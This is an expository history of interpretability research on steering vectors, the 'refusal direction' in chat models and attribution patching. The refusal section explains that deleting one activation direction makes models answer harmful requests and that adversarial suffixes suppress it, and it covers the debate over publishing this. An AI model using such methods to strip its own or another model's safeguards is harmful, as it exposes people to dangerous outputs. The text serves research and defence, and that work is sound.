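The team first took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it before layer 20. The completions didn't get noticeably angrier. Activations from before layer 2 had some effect. But even when scaled up about 2.9 times to match the usual vector's length, they worked less well than activations from layer 20, so the layers in between had added something useful.

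The other test used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next, perplexity is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. The team had GPT-4 write reports on the wedding industry and the shipping industry, then measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with and without a "weddings" vector added at layer 16. They also tried putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unmodified model's, so numbers below 1 are improvements.

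| Sentences | Steering vector | Word in front |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Not about weddings | 0.994 | 1.132 |

This is good evidence that the vector is not equivalent to an extra word, but poor evidence that steering beats prompting. The team acknowledged that no competent prompt writer would just put "weddings" in front of a text.

The vector's side effects depended on the layer where the team added it. Before layer 9, it made the shipping text much harder to predict. At layers 10 to 17, it made wedding text easier to predict and did little harm to predictions of other text. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to damage the model, and the team conceded that some of their striking examples probably damaged it too, since they used larger coefficients. A vector made from the word "worst" was less specific, making neutral and positive restaurant reviews easier to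 predict as well as negative ones.

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) repeated the perplexity test on 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, half of them containing words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". The vector again improved prediction on the wedding-related sentences. They also added the vector at different layers and counted how many completions contained a wedding-related word. Layer 6 worked best, raising the share from about 2% without steering to more than 90%.

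The 90% figure is for one topic at the best layer, and a completion needs only one related word to count. The researchers also tried vectors for a range of topics and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the completions were relevant. The share of relevant completions rose by only 5 to 20 percentage points, with no clear rise for "art". To look for side effects, they gave the model 29,774 factual sentences to complete. The wedding vector made almost no difference to how often the right answer was among the model's top guesses.

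### Vectors that didn't work

The post's section on failures reports that the team tried for about an hour and found no vector that made GPT-2-XL write in French. Adding the vector for "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" produced English sentences, including one with the phrase "the 'appelle' is a mare".

A reader then came closer with GPT-2 small by adding up differences from dozens of sentences that began in English and ended in French. The model wrote text that looked French but meant little. It wrote similar nonsense when given a French prompt without steering, so its limited French was at least part of the problem. Turner tried the reader's vector on GPT-2-XL and noted that it was strong enough to replace over 90% of the content at the positions where it was added.

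Conditional instructions also failed. A vector meant to make the model say a special phrase after the word "goose" produced only disordered text. Small changes to a prompt could greatly change a vector's effect. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but " anger" minus "calm" had little impact, even though the two vectors were of similar length.

Adding "Anger" minus "Calm" left GPT-2-XL's text coherent at a coefficient of 2,000, but a vector from two sentences about weddings made it incoherent at 100. A commenter on the post explained the first result. The model rescales the residual stream before using it, so once the coefficient is large enough to outweigh the original content, raising it further changes little. Later positions can still use the rest of the prompt, so the text can stay coherent if it doesn't depend on the overwritten words. Overwriting may also explain the second result, although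 nobody seems to have tested this. The wedding sentences were up to seven words long, so they overwrote most of an eight-word prompt, whereas "Anger" and "Calm" take up two tokens each.

### A state-of-the-art claim and its withdrawal

The first preprint appeared in August 2023 as *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*. Gavin Leech, who joined the project after the post, formalised the algorithm and wrote most of the paper's text. A September forum announcement, *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, introduced the short name ActAdd and described broad control over the output "without damaging the model's performance on unrelated tokens".

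In October 2024, Turner and colleagues released a revision with a new title, a new co-author and a bolder abstract, in which they claimed state-of-the-art results on detoxification and on turning negative text positive. For detoxification, they used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. For sentiment, they had models continue film reviews in the opposite mood and measured the success rate. They mainly compared their method with PREADD, which adjusts next-token probabilities by comparing the model's predictions under two prompts. Disfluency is perplexity under another model, so lower is better.

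| Model and method | Toxicity | Disfluency | Negative to positive | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.445 | 9.4 |
| OPT, ActAdd | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.564 | 21.0 |
| OPT, PREADD-D | 0.122 | 56.6 | – | – |
| OPT, PREADD-S | 0.134 | 51.7 | 0.624 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3, unsteered | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.417 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3, ActAdd | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.669 | 15.2 |

Even these numbers only weakly supported the sentiment claim. ActAdd's winning score of 0.669 came from Llama 3, a newer model from Meta, while PREADD's 0.624 came from Meta's older OPT. When both methods used OPT, PREADD succeeded more often than ActAdd, though its text was far less fluent. The researchers wrote that only one method beat ActAdd at turning positive reviews negative, and that it did so with a large loss of fluency. But in their table, FUDGE also beat ActAdd, by 0.532 to 0.432, with about the same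 disfluency.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues later dropped this claim, writing in the abstract of a version prepared for the ICLR 2025 conference that ActAdd "does not achieve SOTA" (state of the art). Leech hosts this version as *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (2023), using the original preprint's date, and lists it as a preprint rather than a conference paper. The team had thanked an anonymous ICML reviewer in the earlier revision, so the work had evidently been through peer review at least once by then.

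The new version compared all the methods on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. It added LMA, which combines the predictions of several models, and a second detoxification test using text from /pol/, a notoriously abusive message board.

| Detoxification | RealToxicityPrompts | Disfluency | /pol/ | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.127 | 16.0 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
| ActAdd | 0.101 | 20.4 | 0.305 | 48.0 |
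| FUDGE | 0.103 | 16.2 | 0.269 | 20.5 |
| LMA | 0.104 | 15.8 | 0.232 | 17.9 |
| LMA with classifier | 0.090 | 16.1 | 0.205 | 18.7 |
| SelfDebias | 0.123 | 18.2 | 0.299 | 22.8 |
| PREADD | 0.099 | 16.7 | 0.234 | 19.3 |

| Sentiment | Positive to negative | Disfluency | Negative to positive | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.207 | 17.2 | 0.200 | 18.5 |
| ActAdd | 0.395 | 29.2 | 0.349 | 29.3 |
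| Prompted | 0.265 | 17.9 | 0.246 | 18.4 |
| LMA | 0.423 | 16.7 | 0.378 | 16.7 |
| LMA with classifier | 0.471 | 17.0 | 0.459 | 17.5 |
| SelfDebias | 0.275 | 18.5 | 0.236 | 20.4 |
| FUDGE | 0.367 | 17.9 | 0.302 | 19.8 |
| PREADD | 0.420 | 19.3 | 0.339 | 19.1 |

ActAdd came third of the six methods on RealToxicityPrompts and last on /pol/, and its text was the least fluent in every test. Turner and colleagues explained that stronger methods had since come out, and that ActAdd's advantage was less robust in their standardised tests than it had seemed. The second reason looks more important, because FUDGE and PREADD were already in the October comparison and both clearly beat ActAdd on /pol/.

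The abstract's claim about the method also changed subtly, from "preserving performance on off-target tasks" in the October version to "sometimes preserving" it in the later one. The core result on topics held up and improved slightly. Relevance rose by 5 to 25 points on every topic, with 1,000 completions per topic instead of 100 and a newer model as judge.

### Averaging over many pairs

A difference between two prompts contains everything that distinguishes them, including their length, spelling and rhythm. The obvious remedy is to average over many pairs. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with pairs of examples that show a behaviour and its opposite:

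$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\right)$$

Suppose the first number in an activation reflects the behaviour and the second reflects an accident of wording. If the activations in one pair differ by (3, 2) and those in another by (3, −2), the average difference is (3, 0), which cancels the effect of the wording. Rimsky and colleagues also added the vector at every position after the user's prompt, so it keeps affecting the model as it writes instead of overwriting the opening words.

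Turner co-authored this version of the idea, which did pass peer review. The paper appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and won an Outstanding Paper Award there. Rimsky and colleagues reported that their vectors changed the behaviour of Llama 2's chat models even on top of fine-tuning (further training on examples) and written instructions.

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, 2025), a later workshop paper, reports several limits of steering vectors. Using more than about 80 examples to build a vector brought little further benefit. The vectors worked reliably only on inputs similar to those examples, and adversarial inputs could reverse their effect. They also made the model's predictions worse in general, though less so in larger models.

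It is uncertain how far these results carry over to other models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three related techniques on up to 36 models from 14 families, where the original studies had used only a handful of models. The results varied substantially between models. This is a reason for caution about results from two or three models, but not a failed replication of activation addition, which the paper did not test.

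### Steering against prompting

Interest in steering comes partly from the hope that it will control models better than ordinary methods do. In their survey of the wider field, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) write that changing a model's internal representations may offer more effective, interpretable, data-efficient and flexible control than changing its input or fine-tuning it.

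The most direct test of the "more effective" part is a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took two instruction-following models from Google, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and lists of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, every method had to make the model work it into answers to unrelated requests. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

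$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the overall score zero. A steering vector that makes the model write about bridges instead of answering the question therefore scores zero. To test steering fairly, Wu and colleagues tried several strengths for each vector, chose the best on half of the requests and reported the score on the other half.

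Prompting worked best, and fine-tuning came second. The only activation-editing method competitive with those two was a new one from Wu and colleagues, which trains its vector by gradient descent. The averaged difference that Rimsky and colleagues used did worse, but it was among the best methods tested at recognising whether a concept is present in a text.

The tasks differ from those in the sentiment table above, where ActAdd beat prompting by 0.395 to 0.265, and the quality of the prompts probably differs too, so the two results need not conflict. GPT-2-XL and OPT, unlike Gemma's instruction-following versions, had no training in following instructions, which made prompting a weak baseline in the early work.

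AxBench also suits prompting, because anyone who can name a concept can ask for it. It is weaker evidence about cases where a model ignores or resists its instructions, or where nobody knows how to put the wanted property into words. Turner's team had hoped steering would help in the second kind of case. For example, a model that had read eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might need steering, not prompting, to write eloquent mathematics. Their experiments did not test this, because weddings, toxicity and sentiment are all things that a prompt can ask for.

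### What a working vector proves

Activation addition takes little compute, but it is a fairly weak way to control models. Controlling a model less well than a prompt does not make it weaker evidence about how models represent information.

The experiments show that later layers respond to certain directions in a consistent and meaningful way, although nothing in training required this. The same "weddings" vector had a similar effect on many different texts, while random vectors of the same length as "Anger" minus "Calm" mostly left the character of the completions unchanged. In most computer programs, adding a number to an intermediate value would cause a crash or produce rubbish. Turner's team therefore saw their results as stronger evidence for linear features than an accurate probe would be.

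That is right, but it supports only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are directions. The team searched through prompts, layers and coefficients to find the working vectors it reported, and the French and "goose" failures could mean either that those features aren't directions or that the search was too short. It is also hard to infer what the model does with ordinary text from an edit ten times the size of the original activations.

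*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter standard for interventions meant to explain a model. An edit should change the target answer, leave other answers alone, and alter as few components as possible. Activation addition often meets the first requirement. It met the second in the test on factual sentences but not on /pol/, where disfluency more than doubled. It is not designed to meet the third, since it changes all 1,600 numbers at each position it edits.

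A vector that works also doesn't have to be the model's own representation of anything. *Activation Engineering*, LessWrong's index page for this research, lists a July 2024 post that reports more than 800 steering vectors for "write code", all at right angles to one another. They can't all be the direction in which the model stores the idea of writing code. A vector's label can also be misleading. The maze network's cheese vector at first seemed to represent a motivation to reach the cheese, but subtracting it turned out to act more like hiding the cheese from the network. The team could tell the difference only because they could move the cheese, add the vector as well as subtract it, and try it in other mazes. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector has no corresponding object that can be moved to test its label. Adding such a vector also can't show that the model needs the direction for its normal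 behaviour, which requires deleting the direction and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

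## The refusal direction: one vector tested across many chat models

Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues added and deleted a direction to study refusal, chat models' trained tendency to turn down harmful requests. In April 2024 they posted *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview of a paper from Nanda's MATS group.

Arditi and colleagues first looked for a refusal circuit. Activation patching gave them a rough outline of one but little insight, so they tried a more abstract hypothesis. They proposed that harmful requests with little text in common, such as requests for a phishing email and a bomb recipe, all produce the same feature in the middle of the network. This feature would represent something like "should refuse", and later layers would turn it into an apology. Refusal would then pass through a bottleneck. In each model, their candidate for the feature was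 the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

### Necessary and sufficient

The bottleneck hypothesis makes two predictions. If the direction is necessary for refusal, a model that cannot use it will answer harmful requests. If the direction is sufficient, adding it will make the model refuse harmless ones.

A direction has to pass both tests to look like a bottleneck. Suppose that harmful requests produce two signals. If the model refuses when either is present, adding one signal causes refusal, but removing one doesn't prevent it. If the model refuses only when both are present, removing either one prevents refusal, but adding one to a harmless request does nothing.

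Removing the direction could also stop refusals by breaking the model, so the team scored each answer twice, once for typical refusal phrases and once for harmful content, using a separate safety classifier. Gibberish would count as "not a refusal" on the first score, but the classifier would label it "safe".

Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests in ten categories and led to unsafe answers. Adding it produced refusals in a test on 128 harmless requests. For example, when asked for five books about machine learning, Google's Gemma 7B replied that such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful. Arditi and colleagues had not considered the test on harmless requests when they chose the directions, so passing it is fairly independent support.

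They called the second result unsurprising. Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that adding a "harmfulness" direction raised one model's refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. The necessity result was more novel. Rimsky and colleagues had steered a model against refusal and changed its answers to multiple-choice questions, but the steering did not work well on open-ended requests.

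Most of the earlier posts covered one or two networks, while this one reported the same pattern in several families of open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had its own vector rather than one shared by all of them.

### From the preview to the paper

The NeurIPS version, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), makes the same main claim for 13 models and also measures their other capabilities. These measurements matter for the necessity test because removing the direction might have stopped refusals only by making the models worse at everything. Arditi and colleagues found that the removal had little effect on other abilities.

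The main exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeated the measurement on seven models and found drops of 3 to 8 points. The direction therefore affects more than refusal, though some of the questions, such as the ones about conspiracies, may be close to requests that models refuse.

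Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes, strings of text that attackers append to a request to make a model comply, suppress the refusal direction. The direction weakens when refusal fails even though nobody has edited the activations, so its connection with refusal is not just a product of the researchers' interventions.

Daniel Paleka and Nina Rimsky (now Nina Panickssery), whom the team had thanked for reviewing the post, became authors of the paper. The team remained cautious about interpretation. In the post, they had called the vectors "refusal directions" for convenience and allowed that the vectors might represent harm, danger or something with no human name. In the paper, they describe their result as an existence proof, not a careful study of the best direction. Later researchers have questioned whether there is only a single direction and whether it represents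 refusal.

### How many directions are there?

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for directions that pass both tests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect.

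Several perpendicular directions can each be necessary for refusal, as a toy model shows. Suppose two activations are both 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and the model refuses when their sum is above 1.5.

| Request and edit | Activations | Sum | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no edit | (1, 1) | 2 | Yes |
| Harmful, first activation removed | (0, 1) | 1 | No |
| Harmful, second activation removed | (1, 0) | 1 | No |
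| Harmless, no edit | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Harmless, 2 added to the first | (2, 0) | 2 | Yes |
| Harmless, 2 added to the second | (0, 2) | 2 | Yes |

Each activation passes both tests, and so does every direction between them. But this model has a single rule, which depends only on the sum. So finding a cone doesn't show that a model has several refusal mechanisms.

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for stronger evidence. They first showed that perpendicular directions can interact. Removing one weakened the other in later layers, because those layers compute new activations from whatever remains. They then found several directions that leave each other unchanged at every layer. Each new direction affected refusal less than the previous ones, but still far more than a random direction did. In the model where they removed several together, the effects added up, which suggests that the directions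 did not all work through the same mechanism.

A search through thousands of dimensions could still find directions that the model never uses on ordinary text. The team checked one of the new directions and found that changing only the input text could suppress it. They also acknowledged that optimising all the directions towards the same target answers may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. On this evidence, Arditi and colleagues were right that changing one direction is enough, but more than one direction works.

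The original team also tested only one broad kind of request. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of crime-related requests, requests with missing information and requests that treat the model as human. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would almost always have a cosine close to 0, so most of these directions were related but not identical.

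Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused almost everything. The wording of the refusals differed, however. The direction from requests that treat the model as human produced refusals emphasizing that it wasn't, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. At the strengths used for the main results, refusal was so frequent that the rates had little room to differ, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at weaker settings.

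Removing directions separated the kinds of refusal better. Without the direction for safety refusals, models still turned down about 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into more specific features. They found a small core of features common to all kinds of refusal and many others that appeared in only a few kinds. They studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and do not assume that larger ones work the same way.

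*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, a 2026 replication, supports the original claim within its original scope. Removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% and left the refusal rate on harmless ones at zero. The direction was also consistent across different tasks. The remaining 20% shows that either refusal did not depend entirely on a single direction or the removed direction was an imperfect estimate of it.

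### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a vector found by contrasting the two groups could represent that a request is harmful, that the model will refuse it, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) separated the two using cases where models mistakenly refuse a harmless request or accept a harmful one.

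At the end of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then responded wrongly. A few tokens later, just before the reply, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. The researchers calculated one direction from each position. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request could cause a refusal, so the researchers couldn't tell the two directions apart from this test alone.

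Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. A vector that makes the model classify a harmless request as harmful should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while one that only triggers refusal should leave it at "No". The harmfulness direction tended to change the answer, and the refusal direction generally did not. So Gemma's statement that a reading list is harmful may have been only the usual wording of a refusal, and not a sign that the edit had changed its assessment of the request.

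*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. The model detected harm in middle layers, where the activations carried little information about the text's language. The change that accompanied refusal was largest in late layers and almost at right angles to the harm direction throughout, with a cosine of at most about 0.1. This could explain how a model can recognise harm equally well in several languages but refuse less reliably in some of them. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found in two models that the late refusal signal leads to refusal only if the model's representation of its own persona allows it.

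Models may differ in what information they use to decide whether to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used activation patching on OLMo 3 with 42 pairs of matched requests, swapping progressively more of the directions that carry moral content and measuring what share of the full effect this reproduced. For the model's moral judgement, the share rose from 5% with one direction to 66% with sixteen, but for refusal it levelled off at about a quarter, close to what a single harm direction achieved. Refusal in OLMo 3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm rather than on most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

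In Llama 3.1, by contrast, the shares were 85% for refusal and 79% for judgement, so refusal in that model drew on broad moral content. The result for Qwen 2.5 was unclear. A fourth model, gpt-oss, resembled OLMo 3, but the evidence was only correlational. The samples are small, and the confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal in OLMo 3 includes zero. OLMo 3 also refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in one of the tests, so it is not well suited to studying refusal. Still, the contrast with Llama is a reason not to assume that models share a mechanism because they respond similarly to the same edit.

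Researchers also disagree about how much of the direction safety training creates. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between OLMo 3's refusal direction and its nearest equivalent before fine-tuning. Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 forum post, *Base LLMs refuse too*, which reports that models without safety training also refuse some requests, as evidence that fine-tuning amplifies an existing tendency to refuse. Both could be right if that tendency is weak before fine-tuning or differs between models.

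### The disclosure question

People who publish modified versions of open models began using the finding within weeks, before peer review. Arditi and colleagues had considered that possibility in the post and judged that publishing added no new risk, because other researchers had already shown that a little further training could undo a model's safety training, and versions of the tested models from before any safety training were already public. They hoped that clearly showing how brittle safety training was would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and lead to more robust methods.

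Some defensive work followed. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that relies on a model's internal representation of harm instead of its decision to refuse. On prompts that use persuasion to bypass Qwen2's refusals, it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model. Further training that made models accept harmful instructions barely changed the representation the detector uses. *HARC* (2026) presents a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

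The best argument against posting early is that these defences took a year or more, while the modified models took weeks. Security researchers usually warn the developer privately and publish after a fix, but that would have helped less here because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A delay might have protected later releases, but only if developers had used the time to change how they trained them.

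In a later review of the post, one of its supervisors, evidently Nanda, revisited the decision. He had assumed that anyone who really wanted an open model without refusals would retrain one. "I was wrong on that one", he wrote, explaining that there was real demand for something cheaper and easier, especially among people with few resources. He still thought such models would have been available anyway and that the effect on research mattered more. The post had probably made people more aware of how fragile these safeguards were, but he did not know whether that had changed anything.

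That seems a fair account of the uncertainty, though it comes from someone who helped publish the work and cites no measurement of misuse. Peer review would have delayed the uptake by some months, and referees mainly judge whether a result is sound and important, not whether it is safe to release. The more important choice was how much practical detail to publish with the finding, and the team would have faced that choice whether it published on a forum or at a conference.

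## Attribution patching: a fast estimate checked against direct measurement

Activation patching, which Nanda used to find neuron 1393 in Othello-GPT, swaps a single activation, so it tests only one component at a time. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results for every component at once. Researchers can check these estimates by running the real patches, a direct test that many interpretability methods lack.

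### Two prompts that differ by one name

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda explains activation patching with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct next token is " Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the correct next token is " John". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for this task, which they called indirect object identification.

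The metric is the logit difference, the model's score for " Mary" minus its score for " John". Suppose it is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs the corrupted prompt with one saved activation swapped in. If the logit difference rises from −3 to 2, that activation carried most of the information about who was giving the bag. The model does much of the same processing on both prompts, such as recognising English or predicting a name, so patching mostly does not detect it.

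Nanda patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small this way, one layer and position at a time. The information stayed at the second "John" until layers 7 and 8, then moved directly to the final position. This shows where the information is, but not how the model uses it.

The method's results can mislead in several ways. A patch that only destroys the model's preference gives a logit difference of 0, which looks like 50% recovery on a scale from −3 to 3. GPT-2 small also favours " John" by about 1 whatever the prompt, so Nanda recommends swapping the roles of the two prompts and averaging the results. Probability is a poor metric because it hides partial effects. A patch that raises the log probability of the right answer from −10 to −5 has gone halfway to certainty, but the probability is still only 0.7%. Zhang and Nanda (2024) later studied such choices systematically in *Towards Best Practices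 of Activation Patching in Language Models*, because researchers were using many variants with little agreement on which was best.

The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. The second test misses components when either of two is enough on its own, as in the refusal example with two signals. The results also apply only to the kind of prompt tested. For example, in a small model that completes Python docstrings, one attention head continued repeated text in one part of the circuit and attended to the previous token in another.

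### A straight-line estimate

Every patch needs its own forward pass. GPT-2-XL has 1,200 attention heads (48 layers of 25), so patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Models have far more neurons than heads. According to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a 1,024-token prompt.

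To avoid this, attribution patching treats the model as if it were linear near the corrupted run. Let $f(a)$ be the metric when the model runs on the corrupted prompt with one activation set to $a$. Activation patching measures $f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corr}})$. A first-order Taylor approximation, which extends the slope at the starting point in a straight line, gives

$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla f(a_{\text{corr}}).$$

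Suppose a head outputs (1, 2) on the corrupted prompt and (1.5, 1) on the clean one, and the gradient is (2, −1). The estimated effect is $0.5 \times 2 + (-1) \times (-1) = 2$.

A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation in the network. The full set of estimates takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, which uses about as much compute as two more forward passes. The total is equivalent to about four forward passes instead of 120,000, a 30,000-fold reduction. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the important heads.

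The estimate fails when the slope changes between the two activations. This can happen in attention, where a softmax turns a head's scores into attention weights. When only one score $s$ varies, the weight follows an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is nearly flat at both ends. A slope measured at either end can therefore predict almost no effect even when patching changes the weight a lot.

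| Corrupted score | Clean score | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 8 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| −6 | 2 | 3.51 | 0.08 |

The estimate is accurate for the small change. In the second row it is four times too large, but this does little harm because a researcher who checks the highest estimates with real patches will notice the error. The error in the third row is more serious. The curve is almost flat at −6, so the estimate is about 45 times too small, and the researcher would probably never check that head. Accuracy also depends on the starting point. In the opposite direction, from 2 to −6, the estimate is −3.36 and the true effect is −3.51.

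### What Nanda tested and claimed

Nanda compared the estimates with the results of real patches in GPT-2 small on the names task. The estimates matched well for attention head outputs, the heads' internal parts and most whole layers, and they recovered the broad outline of the known circuit. They matched badly for the residual stream and the first MLP, which in GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the embedding.

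Nanda had expected attribution patching to work almost perfectly on the residual stream near the end of the network, where little computation remains. It did not, because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before using it. Rescaling cancels any change in a vector's length, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. For example, if a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), the first number falls by 1 and the second rises by 1, but the gradient estimate includes only the rise. The resulting error is small for a patch to a single head, which contributes a small part of the stream, but considerable for a patch that replaces the whole stream.

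Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check with real patches or stricter tests such as causal scrubbing. He expected it to do badly on circuits that rely heavily on MLPs or have many layers building on each other, and on anything that requires two changes at once. He also asked others to look for important components that it missed.

The project began at Anthropic in February and March 2022. Nanda left it incomplete and later cleaned it up in his own time, crediting Chris Olah with the suggestion to look at gradient-based approximations. He published the write-up on his own website. Later papers date it to either 2022 or 2023, and the finished text is probably from 2023, since it discusses the docstring study published that year. On 4 June 2023, Nanda posted an excerpt on LessWrong, *How to Think About Activation Patching* (Nanda,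 2023). In it he covers patching in general and tells readers that they don't need to know what attribution patching is. Forum readers could follow a link to the blog post on the method itself, which received even less public discussion than most of the results in this history.

### From components to connections

The first formal test came the same year. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to edges, the connections through which one component's output contributes to a later component's input. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge by the size of its estimated effect and keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

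They compared EAP with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), an earlier method by Conmy and others that removes edges one by one, testing each with a real patch. The three tasks were the names task, docstring completion, and "greater-than", in which a model completes a range of years with a later year. Researchers had already worked out circuits for all three by hand, and the comparison measured how well each method recovered them. EAP did better on two tasks and ACDC on the third, though EAP needed only two forward passes and one backward pass.

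EAP, an approximation, had surprisingly beaten a method based on the real measurement, so Syed and colleagues checked how accurate it was. On the docstring task, its estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large. For the worst outliers, the effect rose steeply at first and then levelled off, as in the second row of the table above. EAP could succeed despite these inaccurate estimates because a method only has to rank most of the right edges above the rest to recover a circuit. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are imperfect, so some of the disagreements with them may not have been errors.

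Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone, and recommended using both. They also noticed that EAP fails completely with some metrics, including KL divergence, which the original ACDC work recommended. KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the unmodified run. In the unmodified run it is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient there is also zero, and so is every EAP estimate. Syed and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and later published it in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP 2024.

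### Two ways to miss an important component

In March 2024 Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who by then included Nanda, took up the request to look for missed components. They used Pythia open language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used attribution patching to choose which components to test first with real patches. A false positive then wastes one forward pass, while a false negative can go unnoticed. They patched corrupted activations into the clean run, so their gradients came from the clean prompt.

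One cause of false negatives was saturated attention, as in the third row of the table. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one, and how well they match determines the attention score. When a patch changes a query or key, the team recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This gives the right answer in the example, 3.51, because the attention weight was the only nonlinear part. Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

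The other cause was cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 10 directly but lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true effect. The team's remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Leaving out the layer responsible for the −9.9 gives an estimate of 10, which raises the neuron's average well above 0.1.

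Kramár and colleagues highlighted three neurons that plain attribution patching had badly underrated, an error GradDrop corrected. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the error, it must have been between indirect routes.

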